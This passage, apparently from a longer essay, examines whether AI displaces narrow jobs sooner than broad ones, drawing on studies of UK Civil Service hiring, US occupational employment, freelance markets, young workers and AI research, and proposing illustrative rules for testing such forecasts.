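The data also mostly predate generative AI. They end in 2023, and the systems they record were mainly built for a single purpose, such as predicting demand or recommending products. A company that pays for a chatbot without developing its own AI would not be counted as using AI. Employment in legal occupations grew by 7.6 per cent relative to the average, partly because this earlier AI had little effect on legal tasks. Language models now draft contracts, so that growth is not a good guide to the next five years.

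### The same test on British government jobs

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, tested average exposure and spread over a period that includes generative AI. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies and had eight language models estimate how much of each task AI could do. They sorted the vacancies into 949 groups by department, profession and grade, and compared how many posts each group advertised before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

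Groups with higher average exposure advertised fewer posts. The difference was not quite statistically significant in the first year but was in each later period, up to March 2026. In the second year, a group that normally advertised three posts a month advertised 10.4 per cent fewer for each standard deviation of extra exposure. The result held when Ledingham and colleagues left out the largest groups, excluded the pandemic from the comparison period or controlled for administrative grades.

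For spread, the corresponding figure was a rise of 3.5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate was positive in every period but never significant, and it varied considerably with the choice of sample. Averaging may have hidden a real effect, because roles with the same department, profession and grade still differ widely in their exposure. But Ledingham and colleagues averaged both measures in the same way and still found an effect of average exposure.

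The study tracks adverts, not employment, and doesn't record whether anyone in these groups used AI. A department might stop advertising because its budget shrank.

The study also has the best evidence that spread and breadth are different. The number of tasks in an advert explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in spread. Ledingham and colleagues calculated this to check that long adverts were not producing the spread artificially, but it also means that we can infer very little about the number of tasks from a result about spread.

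The weak result for spread matters for how employers might use such scores. Ledingham and colleagues label about 31,000 full-time posts "Displacement" roles, because AI could do a similar, fairly large part of nearly every task. Another 92,000 posts, which they label "Augmentation", have almost the same average exposure but more spread. If spread has no effect on hiring, there is little reason to expect the first group to lose more posts than the second.

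### Narrow occupations from 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared official employment figures with the Microsoft researchers' scores for how well a chatbot can help with each occupation's work in *Rethinking Automation Risk*. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by about 4 per cent in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1 per cent in those with the lowest scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply displacing workers, but more than half of that period came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic hit many jobs that people cannot do from home.

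Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast did a little better. Occupations they rated high risk shrank by an average of 3 per cent and those they rated moderate risk by 6 per cent, and both groups did worse than the low-risk group. The difference between the high-risk and moderate-risk groups means little, because the average counts every occupation equally and the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the high-risk group would also have shrunk by about 6 per cent.

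Single occupations are more useful for testing the rule because we can look for pairs with similar scores but different breadth. Broady and colleagues did not measure breadth, so calling one occupation in this table narrower than another is a judgement based on what the work usually involves.

| Occupation | AI score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.40 | −51% |
| Sales representatives for services | 0.46 | +14% |
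| Proofreaders | 0.38 | −33% |
| Technical writers | 0.38 | +9% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.35 | −47% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.37 | +1% |
| Machine feeders | 0.02 | −26% |
| Industrial truck operators | 0.01 | +28% |

The first two pairs fit the rule. In each, the two occupations have similar scores, but only the narrower one shrank. Telemarketers mostly make sales calls, often from a script, while sales representatives also look for clients, visit them and negotiate. Proofreaders check text someone else wrote, while technical writers find out how a product works, often by questioning the engineers, before writing about it.

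The other two pairs show that much besides narrowness affects employment. Switchboard operators and restaurant hosts both do narrow work, largely directing people to the right place. The number of hosts barely changed, perhaps because guests like someone to greet them at the door. Machine feeders and industrial truck operators, most of whom drive forklifts, both have narrow physical jobs that a chatbot cannot help with. The number of machine feeders fell by a quarter, presumably because factory work changed, while the number of truck operators grew by more than a quarter, presumably because of the growth of warehouses.

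These are also only eight occupations, picked from a longer list. Some of the losses probably have older causes, since companies had been replacing switchboard operators with automated menus long before 2019.

### Unemployment has hardly changed

A fall in employment in one occupation does much less harm if the people who lose their jobs to AI find others. Anthropic therefore looked at unemployment in a March 2026 study. It compared the quarter of US workers whose tasks people most often hand to Claude with the 30 per cent whose tasks hardly appear in its data. Unemployment has risen slightly more in the first group since the release of ChatGPT, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

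The exposed group combines narrow and broad jobs. It includes data-entry workers because AI covers 67 per cent of their work, nearly all of it one task, and computer programmers because AI covers 75 per cent of theirs, spread over several tasks. If the rule is right, only the narrow jobs may have lost workers so far, and averaging them with the broad ones would hide the loss. Anthropic mentions a related problem. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, employment might not fall until AI can do at least part of every task in a job, so average coverage could be the wrong measure. Dividing the exposed group by task concentration would be a fairly easy way to check whether employment has fallen only in the narrow jobs.

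### Work that clients buy one piece at a time

A client on a freelance site pays for a particular piece of work. If AI can do it, the freelancer has no other duties that would make the client keep paying. If the rule that narrower jobs are automated sooner holds anywhere, it should hold for freelance work.

Evidence from writing and translation supports the idea that AI automates narrow jobs sooner. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) review research on online labour markets in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* and report that most studies find lower demand or earnings for writing and translation since generative AI arrived. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance site Upwork, reports that adverts for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell at more than twice the rate of all adverts on Upwork between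 the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025.

The researchers also compared how common each of 63 kinds of work was in ChatGPT conversations with how its share of Upwork adverts changed. For 43 of them, the change was what one would expect if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers, with the share falling where people used ChatGPT a lot and rising where they used it little. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use of ChatGPT, and 14 lost share despite little use.

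Some narrow freelance work did well. Adverts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the site as a whole, and software testing gained share in the year to mid-2026. Clients can buy a video edit as a separate job, just as they can a blog post. The difference is probably that ChatGPT could write an acceptable post, while clients still needed someone to produce a finished video.

Most freelance projects also involve more than one task. Adverts unrelated to AI list 3.19 different tasks on average, and AI-related adverts, such as one for building a chatbot into an app, list 3.35. AI-related projects also combine tasks in less familiar ways. In their adverts, 8.4 per cent of task pairs had been rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other adverts.

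Fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5 per cent higher for AI work, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 per cent more hours. Clients seem to be ordering larger projects rather than paying more for the same work.

The freelance work people do alongside AI may therefore be becoming broader, as Gans and Demirer and colleagues say can happen. But the comparison is between two kinds of advert, and AI projects might always have been larger. Upwork could test the rule more directly by checking whether adverts for one task have declined faster than adverts for three tasks in the same category.

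### Travel agents

Travel agents lost much of their work to an older technology, the online booking of flights and hotels. Employment in the occupation fell by more than 60 per cent from its peak, while the pay of those who stayed rose relative to other workers' pay.

Booking a simple return flight was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, so the job was a weak bundle in Garicano and colleagues' terms. Planning a honeymoon across four countries, or getting a family home after a cancelled flight, was harder to hand over. The occupation therefore shrank a great deal but didn't disappear, and the remaining work was more difficult than before. Anyone who predicted that the agents' other tasks would protect their jobs would have been wrong about most of those jobs.

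Average pay could have risen without anyone getting a raise. Suppose six of ten agents earn $30,000 and mostly book flights, while the other four earn $50,000 and plan complicated trips. The average is $38,000. If the first six leave, the average rises to $50,000, although the other four earn the same as before. Broady and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain part of the 26 per cent rise in average pay in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated as high risk.

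### Do young workers lose out because their tasks are narrower?

The clearest change in employment since ChatGPT has been among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) first described it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers. Their summary of the August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extends the figures to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

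One possible reason is that junior workers have narrower jobs. Dominski, Boes and Lee write in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2026) that younger workers tend to concentrate on fewer tasks, while experienced colleagues also do things that require judgement or that only a person may legally do. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and AI can do four of them. If a junior employee does only those four and a senior one does all ten, AI can do all of the junior employee's job but only four of the ten tasks in the senior one's, even though both have the same occupation and exposure score.

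Some of Dominski and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they did not test it. They used the official US household survey to compare occupations in the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for every 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, on a 100-point scale. Total employment did not change significantly, and graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. Most of the decline among young workers was in office and customer-service work, and it was concentrated among people without a degree. Software development and similar occupations contributed little to the decline, although AI had advanced most there.

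The occupations that shrank have routine work in common at least as much as narrow work. A customer-service agent who answers one kind of enquiry all day has a narrower job than most software developers, which seems to support the rule, but employment also fell among office clerks, who do many different things. The occupations that shrank also employ fewer graduates, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is smaller when they account for education.

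Wang and colleagues rated the tasks in 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and found that senior posts were more exposed to AI on average than junior ones, which is a reason to doubt that junior work is easier for AI. The difference may partly be because senior posts are more common in desk jobs, so junior posts could still be more exposed within an occupation. Wang and colleagues have already extracted the tasks from each advert, so they could check whether junior posts list fewer tasks than senior posts in the same occupation.

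They also found that the average exposure of advertised work has been lower since the third quarter of 2023. About 52 per cent of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 39 per cent from changes in the tasks of otherwise similar jobs, and the rest from the two together. The change in mix accounted for 71 per cent of the decline for senior posts, while junior posts changed in both ways. Young people may therefore find fewer openings, and the work in those openings may be different.

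Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the kind of knowledge a job requires. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment has grown in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Language models are trained on textbooks too, so they can replace more of what a new graduate brings to a job. If this explanation is right, breadth gives little protection, because a trainee with ten duties that all rely on codified knowledge would be as easy to replace as a trainee with two.

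The way companies reduce their workforce may matter even more. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and are replaced by people in their early twenties. If AI lets the company manage with 95, it can hire five instead of ten. Total employment falls by 5 per cent and the intake of young people halves, whatever tasks they would have done. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Anthropic estimates that 22- to 25-year-olds are 14 per cent less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation than they were in 2022, although this is barely statistically significant. It found no such fall among workers over 25.

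A hiring slowdown alone would not explain why graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the same occupations. Employers may be giving the remaining junior tasks to more experienced people. Ledingham and colleagues simulated something like this by asking a language model to redesign 80 Civil Service teams with fewer staff. It mostly merged overlapping roles, so the number of different roles fell by 17.7 per cent while headcount fell by 6.4 per cent. The posts it removed were junior and middle-ranking. No manager has carried out these plans, but they illustrate how junior jobs could disappear while senior jobs become broader.

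### Is AI the cause?

All these explanations assume that AI caused the decline, which is still in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that wider economic forces explain weak entry-level hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies began cutting staff just as ChatGPT came out, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Dominski and colleagues also cite studies of Nordic administrative records that find little effect on young workers.

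Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell more than the rest. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they acknowledge that some of the gap opened before people used generative AI widely, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their estimates also depend more on the choice of method once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

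Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for how common it was in each occupation and how that had changed, the decline among young workers shrank by up to half. But they found no similar decline between 2017 and 2022. AI is probably part of the cause, though it is too early to say how large a part, and the evidence that narrow tasks are the reason is even weaker.

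### Narrow jobs and specialised workers

A worker can be specialised even in a broad job. Two clerks may have the same duties, but one may be much better at processing forms and the other at dealing with customers. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, the economists Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann model what happens to such workers when AI changes how much each task matters in their occupation.

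Suppose the two clerks split their time equally between forms and customers. On a scale where an average clerk's work is worth 10 to the employer at either task, the first clerk is worth 12 at forms and 8 at customers, and the second is worth 8 at forms and 12 at customers. Both are worth 10 overall and earn the same. If AI takes over the forms and both spend all day with customers, the job becomes narrower for both, but the first clerk's value falls from 10 to 8 while the second's rises from 10 to 12.

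Freund and Mann estimate that when language models affect office and administrative jobs, people who specialise in processing information tend to leave these occupations and earn less, while those who are good at coordination and dealing with customers tend to stay and earn more. These estimates come from a model fitted to data, not from observed changes in pay. They suggest that a worker's prospects depend on whether AI can do the task they are best at, which can't be inferred from the breadth of the job or from total employment in the occupation.

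## What forecasters expect, and what breadth adds to a forecast

Most employment data come from years when AI could do far less than it can now, but a forecaster has to say which occupations AI will automate next. AI researchers and government economists have both tried, though neither group ranks occupations by task breadth.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 352 AI researchers, who gave even odds that machines would outperform people at truck driving by 2027, at retail sales by 2031, and at all human jobs in about 120 years. In a 2022 follow-up, 738 researchers estimated when AI would technically be able to do every task in a given occupation. Epoch AI reports median answers of 10 years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and 80 years for the last occupations to reach that point. On a separate question about all occupations together, the date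 for even odds moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

The 2022 respondents seem to have been thinking about how hard the work is, and much less about how many tasks it combines. Truck driving comes early in the order and is narrow by task concentration, which fits an ordering by breadth. But the occupations they suggested would be automated last do not fit it as well. They named nurses and therapists, whose work involves being physically present with people; politicians and chief executives, who need status and charisma; and philosophers and AI researchers, who need originality and rigour. A therapist or a philosopher can spend most of the week on one kind of task.

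The forecasters may also have been wrong to expect AI to automate truck driving before AI research. The date they forecast in 2016 for truck driving is a year away, and driverless trucks still cover only a few routes, while AI already does a good deal of the work of AI researchers. The 2022 forecast for trucks extends to 2032, so it could still prove right.

### Official projections

The US government projects employment, which is closer to a measure of job displacement than of AI capability. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, with the Bureau's pages on individual occupations. The figures for accountants and truck drivers are from the previous year's projections.

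| Occupation or group | Projected change | Decade |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −6% | 2025–35 |
| All office and administrative support | −4.0% | 2025–35 |
| All sales occupations | −1.4% | 2025–35 |
| All production occupations | −0.4% | 2025–35 |
| All occupations | +3.5% | 2025–35 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | +3 to 4% | 2024–34 |
| Accountants and auditors | +5% | 2024–34 |
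| Computer and information research scientists | +21.8% | 2025–35 |

Garicano's contrast between accountants and bookkeeping clerks holds in these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 72,800 more jobs for accountants. Jobs for clerks decline slowly, by about 0.6 per cent a year, and the Bureau still expects 144,100 openings for them every year. Since the occupation is shrinking, those openings must come from people who retire or move to other work. A firm can cut its bookkeeping staff by 0.6 per cent a year without dismissing anyone.

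Some of the projected declines have little to do with breadth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects declines for both credit authorisers, who mostly do one task, and legal secretaries, who do many. Both work mainly with documents and records.

Recent employment figures provide an early check on these forecasts. The Bureau had flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in them fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with health care, the fall was 1.6 per cent. Medical secretaries presumably do much the same mix of tasks as other secretaries, so their job growth comes from higher demand.

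The projections are a poor guide to what happens if AI advances quickly. The Bureau assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so the projections can show jobs moving from one occupation to another, but they can't show AI putting large numbers of people out of work.

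The Bureau uses a form of the breadth argument to explain why it expects gradual change. It notes that occupations involve "complex combinations of tasks" and that employers need time to fit new technology into them. This is a reason to expect slow change in general, but it would help to rank occupations only if some combinations were much less complex than others, which the Bureau does not measure.

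### Could general agents make breadth irrelevant?

Some heads of AI companies expect much faster change, and in broad jobs. In Silicon Continent, Garicano reports Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in finance, consulting, law and technology within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made a forecast about tasks rather than jobs. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in 2027.

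Such forecasts are based on the idea that a general agent can do one desk task as readily as another, and can pass work between tasks without handing it to anyone else. A broad job would then outlast a narrow one only until the agent learned the broad job's hardest task.

Faster progress would shorten even that delay. If, at the old pace, AI would be able to do a clerk's last remaining task in 2028 and a consultant's in 2032, doubling the pace would cut the gap from four years to two. The narrow job would still be automated first, but the difference would matter less to anyone planning a career or a pension.

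Garicano replies that firms need people to hold authority as well as to do tasks. A building contract may set a completion date without specifying who gets the wall when the electrician and the plumber both need it on the same day. Economists call the power to settle such matters "residual decision rights". The holder must be someone others will accept as the decider, and whom a firm can fire or a court can hold liable if things go wrong. Garicano thinks AI could acquire this standing in principle, but the courts, registries and professional licences that support it for people took centuries to build.

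As with accountants who sign audits, this argument explains why some people will stay but not how many. It is weakest for the entry-level workers in Amodei's forecast, who seldom make such decisions. Garicano accepts that the disruption to junior careers is real.

Neither argument depends on the number of tasks in a job. Amodei and Suleyman think a sufficiently general agent could automate a job even if it has many tasks. Garicano argues that AI cannot easily replace a judge who hears only one kind of case, even though the job is narrow, because a judgment needs a judge's authority.

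### AI research as a test case

AI researchers have a broad job. They plan experiments, write code, monitor training runs and interpret the results. They do nearly all of this on computers, at companies that badly want to automate it and face few organisational obstacles. If general agents can take over broad desk jobs, AI research should be among the first they take over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how often agents complete the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The table shows their estimated success rates without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

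| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents completed 46 per cent of the shorter tasks and 35 per cent of the longer ones. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, and success at each were independent, they would have completed only 21 per cent of the longer tasks (0.46 × 0.46), so the amount of work does not seem to be the main obstacle. However, researchers choose what to delegate, and may hand over a long task only when it looks straightforward. OpenAI also cautions that these choices may have changed since March, in which case some of the improvement is not due to better agents.

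The kind of task makes a bigger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An engineer who only wrote such code would have a narrower job than a researcher, but on these figures agents would be worse at it than at much of the researcher's work.

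AI research must rank very high on use of AI. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the agents. But so far the researchers have lost tasks, not their jobs, and OpenAI is still hiring. It gives new hires as one reason its work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September.

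A second company's records are consistent with this. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

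A rough calculation shows how much work this could leave for people. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, it makes the pace about 1.8 times what it was. To do that only by taking over steps, it would have to eliminate about 44 per cent of the time each advance used to take, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.44) is roughly 1.8. The other 56 per cent would be human work and waiting for computers. The true division could be quite different, because AI also helps people with steps it does not take over.

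Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers in its measure of progress, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4.

Some forecasters extrapolate from these data to full automation within about a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates also depend on what companies choose to do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist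 wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

The Bureau, by contrast, expects employment of computer and information research scientists to grow by more than a fifth by 2035, partly because firms will need them to develop AI. The Bureau's category includes many more people than the staff of a few AI companies, and employment could keep growing for some years after AI can do most of the work. But if Todd is right about what AI will be able to do, the Bureau's assumption that technology will progress at its historical pace is wrong for this occupation.

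Specialists have recently forecast slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Forecasts from 2022 that put AI research among the last occupations to become automatable probably placed it much too late.

### Four occupations and three rules

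Applying several rules to the same occupations helps show what breadth adds. The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are illustrative judgements, not the results of a survey or statistical model.

| Occupation | AI capability | Task concentration | Separability | Situational variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul driver | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Bookkeeping clerk | 9 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Management consultant | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
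| AI researcher | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

AI capability here means how much of the work machines can do in ordinary conditions, so the ice and roadworks a driver meets count only under situational variety. The driver scores high on separability because the freeway part of a trip can be split from the rest at a depot. The consultant scores low because interviews with the client's staff shape the analysis, and the client has to trust whoever presents it. The AI researcher scores slightly higher than the consultant because watching a training run is easy to hand over, but planning an experiment and interpreting it are hard to separate.

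A narrow-first rule ranks the occupations by task concentration, and an exposure rule ranks them by AI capability. Each uses only one number per occupation, so its order stays the same whatever the forecaster means by "first".

A separability rule ranks jobs by how easily their tasks can be separated from the rest of the work. Separability doesn't affect whether a machine can do a task, and people can use AI for help without separating the task from the job, so for capability and use the rule has to use the exposure order. For displacement, it can multiply capability by separability, because a firm needs both to do without the worker. The resulting scores are 72 for the clerk, 40 for the driver, 32 for the AI researcher and 21 for the consultant.

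| Rule | AI can do the work, or firms use AI for it | Employment falls |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-first | driver, clerk, researcher, consultant | driver, clerk, researcher, consultant |
| Exposure | clerk, researcher, consultant, driver | clerk, researcher, consultant, driver |
| Separability | clerk, researcher, consultant, driver | clerk, driver, researcher, consultant |

All three rules rank the desk jobs in the same order and differ only in where they place the driver. If bookkeeping clerks lose their jobs before consultants do, as seems likely, that won't be evidence for any one rule over the others.

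The driver's rank also depends on situational variety, which none of the three rules includes. Assuming firms keep people in jobs where circumstances change a lot, one could multiply each displacement score by (10 − variety) ÷ 10. The clerk then scores 50, the researcher 13, the consultant 6 and the driver 4, so the driver drops from second to last. If trucks drive themselves only on freeways, where the variety might be 5 instead of 9, the driver scores 20 and returns to second. The choice of route affects the driver's rank more than any plausible change in the concentration rating.

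### What would count against each rule

A rule is of little use to a forecaster unless a specific result by a specific date would show it to be wrong. The table lists a proposed result and date for each rule. Capability and use refer to shares of working hours across the whole occupation, so a truck that can drive itself on only one interstate does not count as doing a driver's job.

| Rule | Capability, by the end of 2028 | Use, by the end of 2027 | Displacement, May 2025 to May 2030 |
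|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-first | AI can do more of a consultant's hours than of a driver's | Firms use AI in more of a consultant's hours than of a driver's | Clerks lose a larger share of their jobs than drivers |
| Exposure | AI can do more of a driver's hours than of a consultant's | Firms use AI in more of a driver's hours than of a consultant's | Drivers lose a larger share than consultants |
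| Separability | No prediction of its own | No prediction of its own | Consultants lose a larger share than drivers, or drivers a larger share than clerks |

The narrow-first rule is already in trouble on use, where consultants are well ahead of drivers. Its best chance is displacement.

Official employment counts alone can't show whether AI has displaced workers, because a freight recession would also put drivers out of work. The comparison should use workers per unit of output, such as drivers per tonne-mile of freight, along with evidence that machines are doing the work people used to do. Consulting has no obvious unit of output, so its result will be the hardest to agree on.

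The simplest way to score a ranking is to take every pair of occupations and count how often the rule puts the right one first, with half a point for a tie. Official projections allow a trial run on three of the four occupations. They show employment shrinking for clerks, growing slowly for drivers and growing fast for research scientists. The separability rule gets all three pairs right. The narrow-first rule gets two right and one wrong, because it ranks drivers as losing jobs before clerks. The exposure rule also gets two right, but it wrongly ranks researchers as losing jobs before drivers. This only illustrates the method, because the projections are themselves forecasts and were public before the ratings in the table existed.

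Four occupations would also be too few for a real test. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of those rankings get at least five of the six pairs right, so a random ranking has a 17 per cent chance of doing that well. A better test would cover several hundred occupations and include pairs of desk jobs that the rules rank differently, such as air traffic controllers and general office clerks.

Forecasters should also say how confident they are, and each forecast could be penalised by its squared error. Someone who gives a 70 per cent probability that clerks will lose a larger share of jobs than drivers would receive a penalty of 0.09 if this happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50 per cent every time would give a penalty of 0.25 per pair of occupations. To test whether breadth improves forecasts, one forecaster would use exposure, separability and situational variety, and another would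 use the same three plus task concentration. If the second forecaster's average penalty is no lower by 2030, knowing how narrow a job is has not improved the forecasts.

Both forecasters would have to name their exposure index in advance, because the indices disagree. Schaal cites a correlation of only 0.31 between one based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) would be a natural choice, because it is a public standard that neither forecaster controls. TechInformed explains that the Bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. That makes the categories unsuitable for predicting use, which they already partly measure. They are also coarse: the top one contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service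 representatives, and the index doesn't show which of them AI will automate first. If task concentration improves forecasts at all, it should do so within a group like that.
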